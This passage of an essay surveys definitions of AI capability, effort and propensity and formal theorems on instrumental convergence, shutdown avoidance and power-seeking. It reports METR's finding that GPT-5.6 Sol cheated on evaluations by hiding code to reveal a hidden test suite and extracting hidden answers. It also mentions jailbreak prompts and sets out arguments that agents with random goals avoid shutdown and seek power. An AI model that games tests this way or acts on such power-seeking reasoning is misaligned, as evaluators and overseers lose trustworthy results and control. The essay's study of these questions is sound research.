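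Even a correct inference shows only how well the agent achieves its goal in the situations the observer has seen. A robot that wins every chess game may be bad at protecting its power supply. To predict whether it would achieve the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, an observer needs evidence about its other skills and so has to choose what to test.

### Who chooses the tasks

In practice, researchers test AI systems on a finite list of tasks, which usually reflects what people can do. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defends this choice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking account of its built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks differ from those it has seen before. If one system learns a puzzle from ten examples and another needs a million to become equally good, the first is more intelligent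 by this definition. Chollet argues that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, so researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence and give it starting knowledge similar to a human's.

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that are easy for people but hard to solve by memorisation or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that this approach may measure aptitude for a particular class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

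Legg and Hutter take the opposite view of efficiency. They judge a system by its success across many environments, whether that success comes from a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of stored answers. Both views are partly right when applied to the convergence thesis. A machine with a vast store of knowledge about security systems could be hard to switch off even if it learned that knowledge very inefficiently. But if people respond with obstacles it has never met, its speed of learning matters.

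*A Matter of Time* (2026) objects that standard tests let a system acquire skill on tasks someone else has defined, without having to keep itself in existence. Its alternative divides the skill a system gains by the data, energy, development and time used to gain it, then multiplies the result by a measure of how well the system stays viable. This may suit the study of living things, but it makes staying in existence part of being capable. Anyone who used it to argue that capable agents preserve themselves would therefore be assuming part of the conclusion.

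*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that equals or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. The paper starts with people because they are the only existing example of general intelligence. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the dominant model in human intelligence testing. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues test AI systems with the kinds of tasks psychologists give people and combine the results into a score from 0% to 100%.

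The problem of weights also arises, on a smaller scale, when scores for different abilities are combined. If one system scores 100%, 100% and 10% on three abilities and another scores 65% on each, the uneven system has the higher ordinary average (70% to 65%), but the even one has the higher geometric mean (65% to about 46%), which penalises weak areas more heavily. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under a range of such formulas, because a severe deficiency in one ability usually impairs a person's overall functioning. The "Levels of AGI" framework, proposed by Morris and colleagues in 2023 and described in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), instead keeps depth of performance separate from breadth. This preserves more information than a single score, but someone still has to decide which tasks count towards breadth.

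A measure can use human abilities as a yardstick without using human goals as the standard of success. Engineers measure engines in horsepower, for example, but an engine's power doesn't depend on horses' goals. Similarly, the Hendrycks score could be used to compare two machines whose goals no human shares, provided both tried to do well on the test. However, a human yardstick does affect which abilities people notice. People designing tests for humans have no reason to include abilities that only a program might have, such as running a thousand copies of itself. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans would not score especially high on a universal scale, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

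*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that neither Chollet's definition nor the human-testing approach specifies whether doing prompted tasks well is enough for general intelligence. Neither takes into account whether a system sets its own goals. A system could therefore get a perfect score and pursue nothing after the test, and a sand-counter could leave every answer blank because the test didn't serve its goal.

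## Defining capable as success when the system tries

A sand-counter that leaves a test blank scores zero, but it might have been able to answer the questions. To find out what it can do, an evaluator has to set aside the questions it didn't attempt. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use this idea to define capability. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it tried. Philosophers have analysed human abilities in this conditional way since the early twentieth century. The difficulty with language models is saying what "trying" means.

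### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin start with a crude test and then improve it. In the crude test, an evaluator gives a model one problem under one set of conditions and concludes that the model has the ability if and only if it solves the problem. To show the flaw in this test, they imagine testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

Kevin might guess right about a single vase, and a program that picks every word at random will very occasionally answer a question correctly. The definition therefore has to require reliability, so the evaluator needs to test a range of problems. More reliable success is stronger evidence of the ability.

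The definition also has to separate competence from performance. Kevin might fail because the room is dark and still have his skill. Language models' scores also change with the wording of the prompt, whether it includes worked examples, and the procedure that picks each word from the probabilities the model computes. A "jailbreak" prompt can make a model answer a request that it normally refuses. Under the simplest definition that allows for this, a model can do X if there are some conditions in which it reliably does X. Harding and Sharadin suggest that machine-learning researchers mostly use this definition.

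This definition is too broad, because it counts coincidental successes. Kevin might get every vase right because he has seen them all before, with their labels, or because he sorts them by wear and the forgeries happen to be the most worn. Harding and Sharadin report a similar case with BERT, an early language model. It scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

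In their simplest case, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is the correct sum, but a model that couldn't add would have done the same. If every prompt contained the right answer, such a model would always be right, and it would count as able to add under the simple definition.

### The perturbation test

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their account, a model can do X if and only if there are background conditions under which, across problems, it reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They call such output "trying", though they don't insist on the word.

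To test whether an output is directed at adding, the evaluator changes the input and runs the model again. A change that matters for addition, such as replacing 23 with 24, should change the output. A change that doesn't matter, such as writing "plus" instead of "+", should leave it the same. These are the results one would expect:

| Instruction before "What is 23 + 34?" | Output | With 24 instead of 23 | With "plus" instead of "+" | Directed at adding? |
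|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | 57 | No |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | 57 | Probably another number | Probably another number | No |

The random number would stay the same about one time in eleven, so the evaluator should try several changes. They can also test whether the model is only repeating the number in its instruction by changing that number to 62 and checking whether the output changes to 62.

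A model can try without succeeding. For example, a model might add each column but not carry. It gives 52 for 27 + 35 and 53 for 28 + 35, and rewording the question doesn't change its answers. It passes the perturbation test, so it counts as trying to add, and its wrong answers count as failures. It gets 23 + 34 right only because that sum needs no carrying.

In the full procedure, the evaluator defines X and what counts as success, writes many problems, and runs the model on them under several sets of conditions. The evaluator then applies a test of trying, chosen in advance, to every output and discards those that fail. The model can do X if and only if it reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions. A negative verdict is less secure than a positive one, because nobody can try every prompt.

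Harding and Sharadin admit that the perturbation test won't suit every ability. When a model translates a sentence, almost any change to the sentence matters, so there may be nothing irrelevant to change. The test also can't distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs. In such cases they think evaluators may have to look inside the model.

### Models that rarely try

When an evaluator discards the outputs where a model didn't try, the remaining success rates can be hard to compare. Suppose one model tries to solve 90 of 100 problems and solves 80, while another tries only 5 and solves them all. Their success rates are 89% and 100%. The second model might be better, or it might attempt only the easy problems. Harding and Sharadin recommend caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of problems.

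If "capable" means only that a system succeeds whenever it tries, then a rock is capable of addition, because it never tries and so never fails. A usable definition must either require some attempts or be based on what would happen if the system did try.

Harding and Sharadin discuss a harder version of this case, in which developers train a model so well that no prompt can make it try to write hate speech. They think we would want to say that the training removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest borrowing an amendment from the philosophy of human ability, which says that an agent can do X if some action is practically available to it and trying that action would result in X. For a language model, they propose to measure how available an action is by the probability that the model produces a text that counts as the action.

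The amendment rules out the rock, but it makes ability depend partly on propensity. As training makes a model less likely to write hate speech, writing it becomes less available as an action, and at some point the model no longer counts as able to do it. That may be harmless if the probability is zero under every possible prompt, but if it is only tiny, an evaluator who wants to know what the model could do should keep looking for conditions that raise it.

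### Whether trying requires agency

A pocket calculator passes the perturbation test. Changing 23 to 24 changes the sum it displays, but pressing the keys with a different finger doesn't. In this sense, the calculator tries to add, so trying requires no agency, or at least no more than a calculator has. Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether language models are agents and say that their account applies either way. They see the condition as a step towards treating trying the way Dennett's intentional stance treats goals.

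This makes ability easier to establish than optimisation power, which an observer can't calculate without knowing the agent's goal. An evaluator testing whether a model can repair functions needs to know only whether each output is an attempt at a repair, not whether the model is attempting it for its own sake or to get more computing time.

Under this definition, "capable" means only that a system succeeds when it tries, so we can't infer much about how it will use its abilities from a list of them. A calculator, for example, can add numbers but doesn't use the sum for anything.

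### Who chooses the ability

Someone has to choose X, normally a person with a use for the answer. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) list what evaluators choose: the capability, the task, the source of the inputs, the criteria for a good output, who or what judges it, the metric and the baseline. They adopt Harding and Sharadin's distinction between a model's identity and its background conditions. They also warn against confusing a criterion with the metric used as a proxy for it. When a model repairs a program, for instance, the criterion might be that the program works, while the metric is the share of tests it passes.

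Even a general list of abilities depends on people's choices. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, describe a system by the level of difficulty it can handle. They compare this to the high jump, where knowing that an athlete can clear two metres tells us more than knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts, because she may have set the bar low. They chose 18 capabilities relevant to general work, such as those involving memory and social understanding, and rated from 0 to 5 how much of each a problem demands. Most adults could meet a demand at level 1, and only a small minority could meet one at level 5.

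These choices determine which questions evaluators ask, but not the answers. A model that can repair functions could still do so if everyone stopped wanting them repaired. Once X is defined precisely, changing what people want without changing the system doesn't affect whether the system can do X.

It is harder to call a system capable without saying of what, because that requires a list of abilities and weights for them, as averaging over many goals did. But the convergence thesis supplies a list. An evaluator can ask whether a system can copy itself to another computer, earn money or get around an off switch, even if nobody wants it to do any of these. The answers would be separate claims about ability that nobody would have to combine into one number.

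### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The standard of success can make more difference than the choice of task. In June 2026, besides the two estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon already mentioned, METR gave a third, which it got by discarding the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
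| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested using the same agent program.

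Each row measures ability differently. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can get the score by any means. Counting it as failure measures how often the model solves the task as set, with every other run treated as a failed attempt. Discarding the runs where the model cheats is close to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, since a model that extracts the answer isn't trying to solve the task.

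Suppose a model solves 5 tasks out of 10 honestly, fails 1 and cheats on 4. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if the evaluator discards those runs and 90% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheated only on tasks that were too hard for it, 50% is the right figure and 83% is much too high. If it cheated because that was quicker, it might have been able to solve all four honestly, so 50% may be too low.

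METR couldn't tell how much each of these applied. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The model's rank is uncertain too. Transformer points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

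METR still concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not far beyond the state of the art. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

The conditional analysis gives evaluators a reason to rerun the tasks under different conditions. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. If a new wording made GPT-5.6 Sol attempt the long tasks honestly, evaluators would no longer have to guess how honest attempts would end.

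### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

A harness is the program that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, compares two harnesses on the same games. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the aim. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

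The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. Astra's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Those two runs also differed in how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, but the gap remains when that is equal:

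| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra did far better than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why memory might matter so much. After each move, the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model had to interpret the game from scratch. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its models, but ARC Prize's own results for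 Astra support the explanation.

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function, which is fixed by its parameters and architecture, and treat the rest as background conditions. On their definition, one favourable set of conditions is enough, so Astra can play these games almost perfectly. They also recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best, because the same conditions can hold one model back more than another. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models and uses the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Comparing scores across the two is misleading, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness.

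Discarding failed attempts is also difficult to justify in ARC-AGI-3. A player that never works out the aim of a game isn't trying to win it, so discarding those runs would remove the failures the test is meant to detect. The evaluator should therefore define X as working out what the game rewards and then achieving it.

The definition has to limit how much help the conditions provide. Suppose a harness passes every chess position to a separate chess program and the model copies out the reply. The moves depend on the position, not the harness's wording, so they pass the perturbation test, but the skill isn't the model's. Harding and Sharadin say that sufficiently complex additions create a new model, but they don't give an exact boundary. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own code, and attributed the results to the model and its tools together.

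The conditions in which a system will run matter more than the boundary for predicting what it will achieve. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment. If a filter blocked all the hate speech a model wrote, the model would keep its general ability to write hate speech, but the system as a whole couldn't use that ability. When an agent can write its own tools or change its own settings, the evaluator also has to consider the conditions the agent could create for itself.

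### Having an ability and using it

Suppose two models each receive 1,000 requests for a phishing email. The first refuses 990 and writes a convincing email for 8 of the other 10. The second tries every time and writes a convincing email for 8 of the 1,000. Although they succeed equally often, the first model is much better at writing phishing emails and much less inclined to write them.

Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to explain how some methods affect a model. Fine-tuning on people's ratings of its answers mostly makes a model less likely to try harmful things, and for most abilities it doesn't change how often the model succeeds when it tries. Showing the model a few worked examples makes it more likely to try the intended task. Asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it is trying. They recommend reporting how likely a model is to try as well as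 its ability, since both affect what it will do in practice.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much of its ability a model uses. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They object that earlier measures, including the one by MacDermott and colleagues, which Everitt helped to write, don't separate this from capability. Their own measure is

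GD = (actual score − chance score) / (predicted score − chance score)

The predicted score is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. If random actions score 0.2, the predicted score is 0.8 and the model scores 0.5, its goal-directedness is (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2), or 0.5. A model with limited abilities can still have a goal-directedness of 1 if it makes full use of them. A value above 1 would mean that the evaluators had underestimated the model's abilities.

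Everitt and colleagues predicted a model's score on a task by testing the parts of the task separately. The tasks used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. In one task, Information Gathering, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulated an agent that made errors as large as the model's, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and stacked them. The predicted score was the average tower height over 10,000 simulations, and the chance score came from pairs of blocks picked at random.

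Three other tasks involved building two towers of nearly equal height. In Cognitive Effort, the model knew the heights and only had to name an arrangement. In Plan and Execute, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions were replaced with random ones and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined the difficulties, so the model had to measure, plan and build. For these tasks, the researchers separately tested how well each model could think of arrangements, evaluate them, choose among them and build a specified one.

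They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, but seemed to fall slightly short whenever they had to measure the blocks. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and went on without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan.

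The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order, with some exceptions, on a test of how persistently they rebuilt a fallen tower. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it stayed far below its predicted score.

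The method depends on a model trying harder at the small tests than at the whole task. If it also makes little effort in the small tests, the method will predict too low a score and overestimate the model's goal-directedness. In the example above, if the model could really have scored 0.9, its goal-directedness is 0.43 instead of 0.5. The model must also understand how the parts fit together, or it may fail because it plans poorly. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. They also checked that longer conversations didn't explain the drop in performance.

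The measure depends on a human-set goal because it scores systems on the task in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that models may also have goals from training, such as keeping answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. A sand-counter that ignored the task would get a low score, as it would under universal intelligence. Basing the score on the system's own goal would avoid this, but the evaluator would then have to predict how well the system could achieve that goal.

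### Measuring propensities

A model's effort is only one of its propensities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a general way to measure such tendencies and test whether they help to predict a model's answers. They start from a standard model of ability in educational testing, which gives the probability of success on a problem as

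P(success) = σ( *a* (θ − *b*) )

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the problem, *a* is how sharply success depends on the difference between them, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The probability of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it always increases with ability.

More of a propensity isn't always better. Suppose someone offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payments are $10, $15 and $5, so a test-taker who wants the most money on average should take the middle option. A reckless one takes the third and an overcautious one takes the first. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each problem an ideal band, from a lower limit *l* to an upper limit *u*:

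P(success) = A × σ( *a* (θ − *l*) ) × σ( *a* (*u* − θ) )

In this formula, θ is the strength of the propensity. A is set so that success is certain in the middle of the band, and *a* is larger for narrower bands so that the probability of success is close to one half at each limit. In the risk aversion example, the limits are −3 and 1. With a typical value of *a*, a test-taker at −1 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and one at 3 succeeds about 4% of the time. If there is no upper limit, the formula reduces to the standard model of ability.

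To apply it, they wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being outgoing and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. Another language model, GPT-4.1, assigned each question its band using written guidelines. They then tested twelve language models, using system prompts that pushed each propensity up or down to varying degrees, and estimated each θ from the right and wrong answers. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the prompted level and the estimated θ was at least 0.9. Without any system prompt, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, which indicates extreme risk-seeking.

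Next, they trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers received ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, and others also received the propensity bands. Each question came with a text, but only half the texts contained the answer, so a model did badly if it guessed too readily or gave up too soon. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranked a random success above a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. Adding the propensity to answer beyond one's knowledge raised the average score from about 0.68 to 0.69.

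Romero-Alvarado and colleagues repeated the comparison on six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity, including law school admission questions. When the classifiers had seen other questions from the same benchmarks, propensities made no clear difference. On benchmarks the classifiers had not seen, the measure rose by 0.019 on average and improved for 10 of the 12 models, a small gain but unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents that work on long tasks or with others, but they haven't tested this.

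Their method also marks answers right or wrong by a standard that people chose, which is making the most money on average. Suppose an agent needs exactly $500 tonight to keep its computer running, and the 1% gamble is its only chance of getting the money. The agent would count as reckless for taking the gamble, even though that is the best means to its goal. An evaluator could avoid this by varying the odds and prizes and recording which options the agent takes, without marking any as correct.

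## Whether the definitions yield convergence

An agent that needs $500 to keep its computer running has a reason to gamble because of its particular goal and circumstances. The convergence thesis is more general and concerns agents whose goals nobody knows. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied it by treating the goal as a random draw and working out how often an agent that chooses well by its own goal would stay on, gather resources or keep its options open.

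### Drawing a goal at random

A simple way to choose a utility function at random is to draw a number between 0 and 1 for each outcome, independently and from the same distribution. Every outcome then has the same chance of being the agent's favourite.

Suppose a robot with such a utility function can let an engineer switch it off, which leads to one outcome. If it stays on, it can choose among three others: playing chess, counting sand and writing poems. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest utility, so a maximiser stays on with probability 3/4. The calculation does not use any information about what people want from the robot.

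Tarsney uses weaker assumptions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not make a utility function more or less likely, every range of utility functions must have a nonzero probability, and the agent must not be indifferent between all outcomes. He intends these conditions to express ignorance about an agent's goals. They also give 3/4 here if ties are ignored.

### Dividing up the outcomes

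Now suppose the engineer lets the robot choose one of six parking bays before she switches it off. If each bay counts as a separate outcome, there are nine outcomes, and the robot stays on in three of them. The probability that it stays on falls to 1/3, although its options while on haven't changed. An observer could raise the probability again by counting each of the 20 possible first moves in chess as a separate outcome. The robot would then stay on in 22 of 28 outcomes, or about 79%.

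The bays matter only because the robot can choose between them. If the engineer rolls a die to pick the bay, the value of being switched off is the average of six utilities, and the robot compares this average with the best of the three outcomes available if it stays on. With utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it stays on about 85% of the time. The probability therefore depends on how many outcomes the agent can bring about, and an observer can't change it by describing shutdown in more detail.

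But someone still has to decide whether two bays are different outcomes. People would probably count them as one because they don't care where an idle robot stands, but a robot with an alien goal might care a lot. If an observer merges outcomes whenever the difference doesn't matter to people, human goals influence which goals a machine could have. If the observer instead treats every physical difference as something a machine could care about, both sides have endless outcomes and we learn very little by counting them.

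Thorstad bases an objection on a similar case, replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move through freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most utility functions favour entering it. If one accepts this result, designers can easily make AI safe by teaching it about Dreamland. Or one could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar these states are and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but it undermines the argument that agents avoid shutdown because shutdown is only one state.

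### The power-seeking theorems

The best-known formal results come from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In the simplified version that Thorstad presents, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives it a reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 reduces the value of later rewards. The power of a state *s* is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[ V*(*s*) − R(*s*) ]

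Here V*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward in *s* itself, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Turner and colleagues subtract R(*s*) because power is about the future. The factor in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A robot that is permanently off gets the same reward forever, so its power is 0.5. A robot that can choose any one of three activities (chess, sand or poems) and continue it forever has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three random numbers. If it could instead choose among six parking bays and stay in one forever, its power by this definition would be higher, at about 0.86.

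The theorems hold even if rewards aren't spread evenly. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of redistributing its rewards among the states. If one state lets the agent do everything another does, after a relabelling of states, then at least as many of these versions give more power to the state with more options as give more power to the other. A second theorem covers two actions that lead into separate regions, where one region contains a relabelled copy of the other. At least as many versions make it optimal to enter the larger region as the smaller one. In their example, an agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down permanently. Under most versions, the room with more options is better than the other room, and either room is better than shutdown.

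The regions have to be separate because reaching a powerful position can require a detour. Suppose a robot needs a particular one of three tools as soon as possible. It can go straight to a storeroom that has two of them, or first to a workshop that has the third and then to the storeroom. Going to the workshop keeps all three tools within reach, but for two of the three possible goals the robot goes straight to the storeroom.

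Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the argument in 2022 to agents that don't choose optimally but are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing their goals can redirect them from one outcome to another. In the basic case, a robot that often makes mistakes still stays on for three quarters of the ways of assigning utilities, on average, if it treats all outcomes alike apart from their utility. The same is true of a robot that always chooses the outcome with the lowest utility. The result doesn't hold for a robot that drives to its parking bay whatever its goal, because changing its goal doesn't change its choice.

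This makes the result less fragile, since real agents are never optimal. But an observer may then learn very little about an agent's reasons from its tendency to stay on. The robot that picks the worst outcome stays on as often as the maximiser, even though staying on doesn't help that robot get anything it wants. To claim that a system stays on *because* this serves its goal, we still need an account of rationality.

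### Which tendencies random desires produce

Gallow asks the same question with different assumptions. He treats the agent's desires as random and assumes that the strength of its desire for each possible world has the same expected value, is as likely to exceed that value by a given amount as to fall short by it, and is independent of how much the agent desires any other world. He proves that in any one-off decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, such as building a bigger computer or leaving the computer alone.

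A robot with four plans may be equally likely to prefer either of any two. It can still stay on three times out of four, because three of the plans begin with staying on.

Gallow finds that random desires produce three tendencies, one of which is to leave less to chance. Suppose two options each have a guaranteed outcome, while a third leads to one of two other outcomes with equal probability. The gamble's value is the average of its two outcomes' values, so it is less likely to be very high or very low. If desires follow a bell curve, the agent chooses each guaranteed option about 35% of the time and the gamble about 30%. The effect is mild, and Gallow proves that in a choice among three acts that lead to different worlds, the agent takes each one at least 25% of the time.

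A robot with random desires also tends to keep them. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make it choose A. If it cares how it gets A as well as whether it does, it has three outcomes to compare: A with its old desires, B with its old desires, and A with its new ones. When the values of all three come from the same distribution, the robot changes its desires only one time in three. This assumes that the robot judges the future by its present desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires it to do so.

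The remaining tendency is to keep more choices open for later. Imagine a game with ten prizes in which a robot can take the one available today, which ends the game, or wait without penalty and choose from the other nine tomorrow. The robot prefers today's prize to any particular later one half the time, but to all nine only one time in ten, so it usually waits.

But favouring more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent that settles on a whole plan in advance is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many more plans begin with playing. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek resources, technology or greater intelligence. If anything, he thinks, becoming more intelligent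 leaves more to chance, because the agent can't predict what it will choose afterwards.

A commenter on Gallow's earlier online draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that more control over the future is valuable for the vast majority of random goals, so most agents would begin by improving their technology, intelligence or resources. Gallow replied that better technology may open up more plans, but those plans may also be less predictable, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger. The commenter answered that even if an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, nearly all of the *best* plans might begin with improving technology. The commenter described a world without either of Gallow's effects, where the agent knows exactly what its actions do, and technology makes the effect of each action ten times as large without adding any new actions.

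Whether the commenter is right depends on whether similar outcomes have similar values. Suppose a robot starts at 0 on a line and has two moves. It can step one metre left or right twice, or spend the first move on an upgrade and then step ten metres left or right. It ends up at −2, 0 or 2 without the upgrade, and at −10 or 10 with it. If the five places have independent random values, the robot upgrades 40% of the time. If value instead rises steadily to the left or to the right, the robot always upgrades.

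Gallow's independence condition and Tarsney's condition about swapping utilities both exclude steady patterns like this. But many goals have such patterns. For example, an agent that wants another digit of pi usually wants the one after that too. This is a good reason to expect technology to be useful more often than Gallow's result suggests, but it depends on an assumption about what goals are like, so it is no longer an argument from ignorance.

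### Ways of having more power

Tarsney compares the positions an agent can reach in a decision tree. At each position, the agent can bring about some set of lotteries over final outcomes by following one strategy or another. It has more power when this set is larger, and Tarsney proves a different result for each of four senses of "larger":

| What makes a position more powerful than another | What an agent with random goals does |
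|---|---|
| It offers every lottery the other offers, and more | Takes it more often than not |
| It extends the other's lotteries in every direction | Takes it with probability 1 |
| It offers every lottery the other offers, and more, after a relabelling of outcomes | Takes it at least as often as not |
| It extends the other's lotteries in every direction, after a relabelling of outcomes | Takes it more often than not |

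The relation in the top row gives an answer to Dreamland. Suppose the robot can stay on now and still park in any bay or switch itself off later, with the same result as being switched off now. Staying on then includes everything that shutdown offers. The robot prefers to stay on for three quarters of its possible goals with one bay and for a third with six, and it is indifferent for the rest. However many bays there are, it never has a reason to prefer being switched off now. Tarsney similarly argues that information is useful when it is free, because an agent can always ignore it.

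The answer works only if the robot doesn't care when or how it is switched off. Gallow thinks that in real decisions every act leads to different possible worlds, and that an agent may care about these differences. An agent whose greatest desire is to calculate digits of pi might not want to stop calculating in order to take over the world. In decisions like these, no option includes everything another offers. Tarsney agrees that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs and treats complete inclusion as an idealisation. He adds that if nobody knows an agent's preferences, an aversion to seeking power is presumably no more likely than an attraction to it. The agent may then still be more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, but this isn't certain.

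Many pairs of positions have no ranking at all. In one of Tarsney's examples, reduced here to three outcomes, an agent can *protect* itself by eliminating one outcome and facing the other two with equal probability. Or it can *promote* one outcome, which then has a probability of 3/5, while the others have 1/5 each. The better choice depends on how easy the agent is to please:

| The agent's goals | Expected utility of protecting | Expected utility of promoting |
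|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| One outcome is worth 1, two are worth 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An observer can't say which option an agent will probably choose without some evidence about its goals or the process that produced them. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of every agent with random goals.

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power is valuable to almost any maximiser, whether it is easy or hard to please. Suppose an agent's favourite outcome is worth 0.91, absolute power would guarantee that outcome, and a failed attempt to get that power is worth 0. If the agent expects 0.5 without trying, it should try whenever its chance of success is above 55%. If it expects 0.8, the chance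 has to be above 88%. An agent with good prospects therefore has much less reason to take the risk. Tarsney also expects power to predict behaviour less well in a world with many strong agents, where none can hope for absolute power and seeking it is dangerous.

### Thorstad's objections

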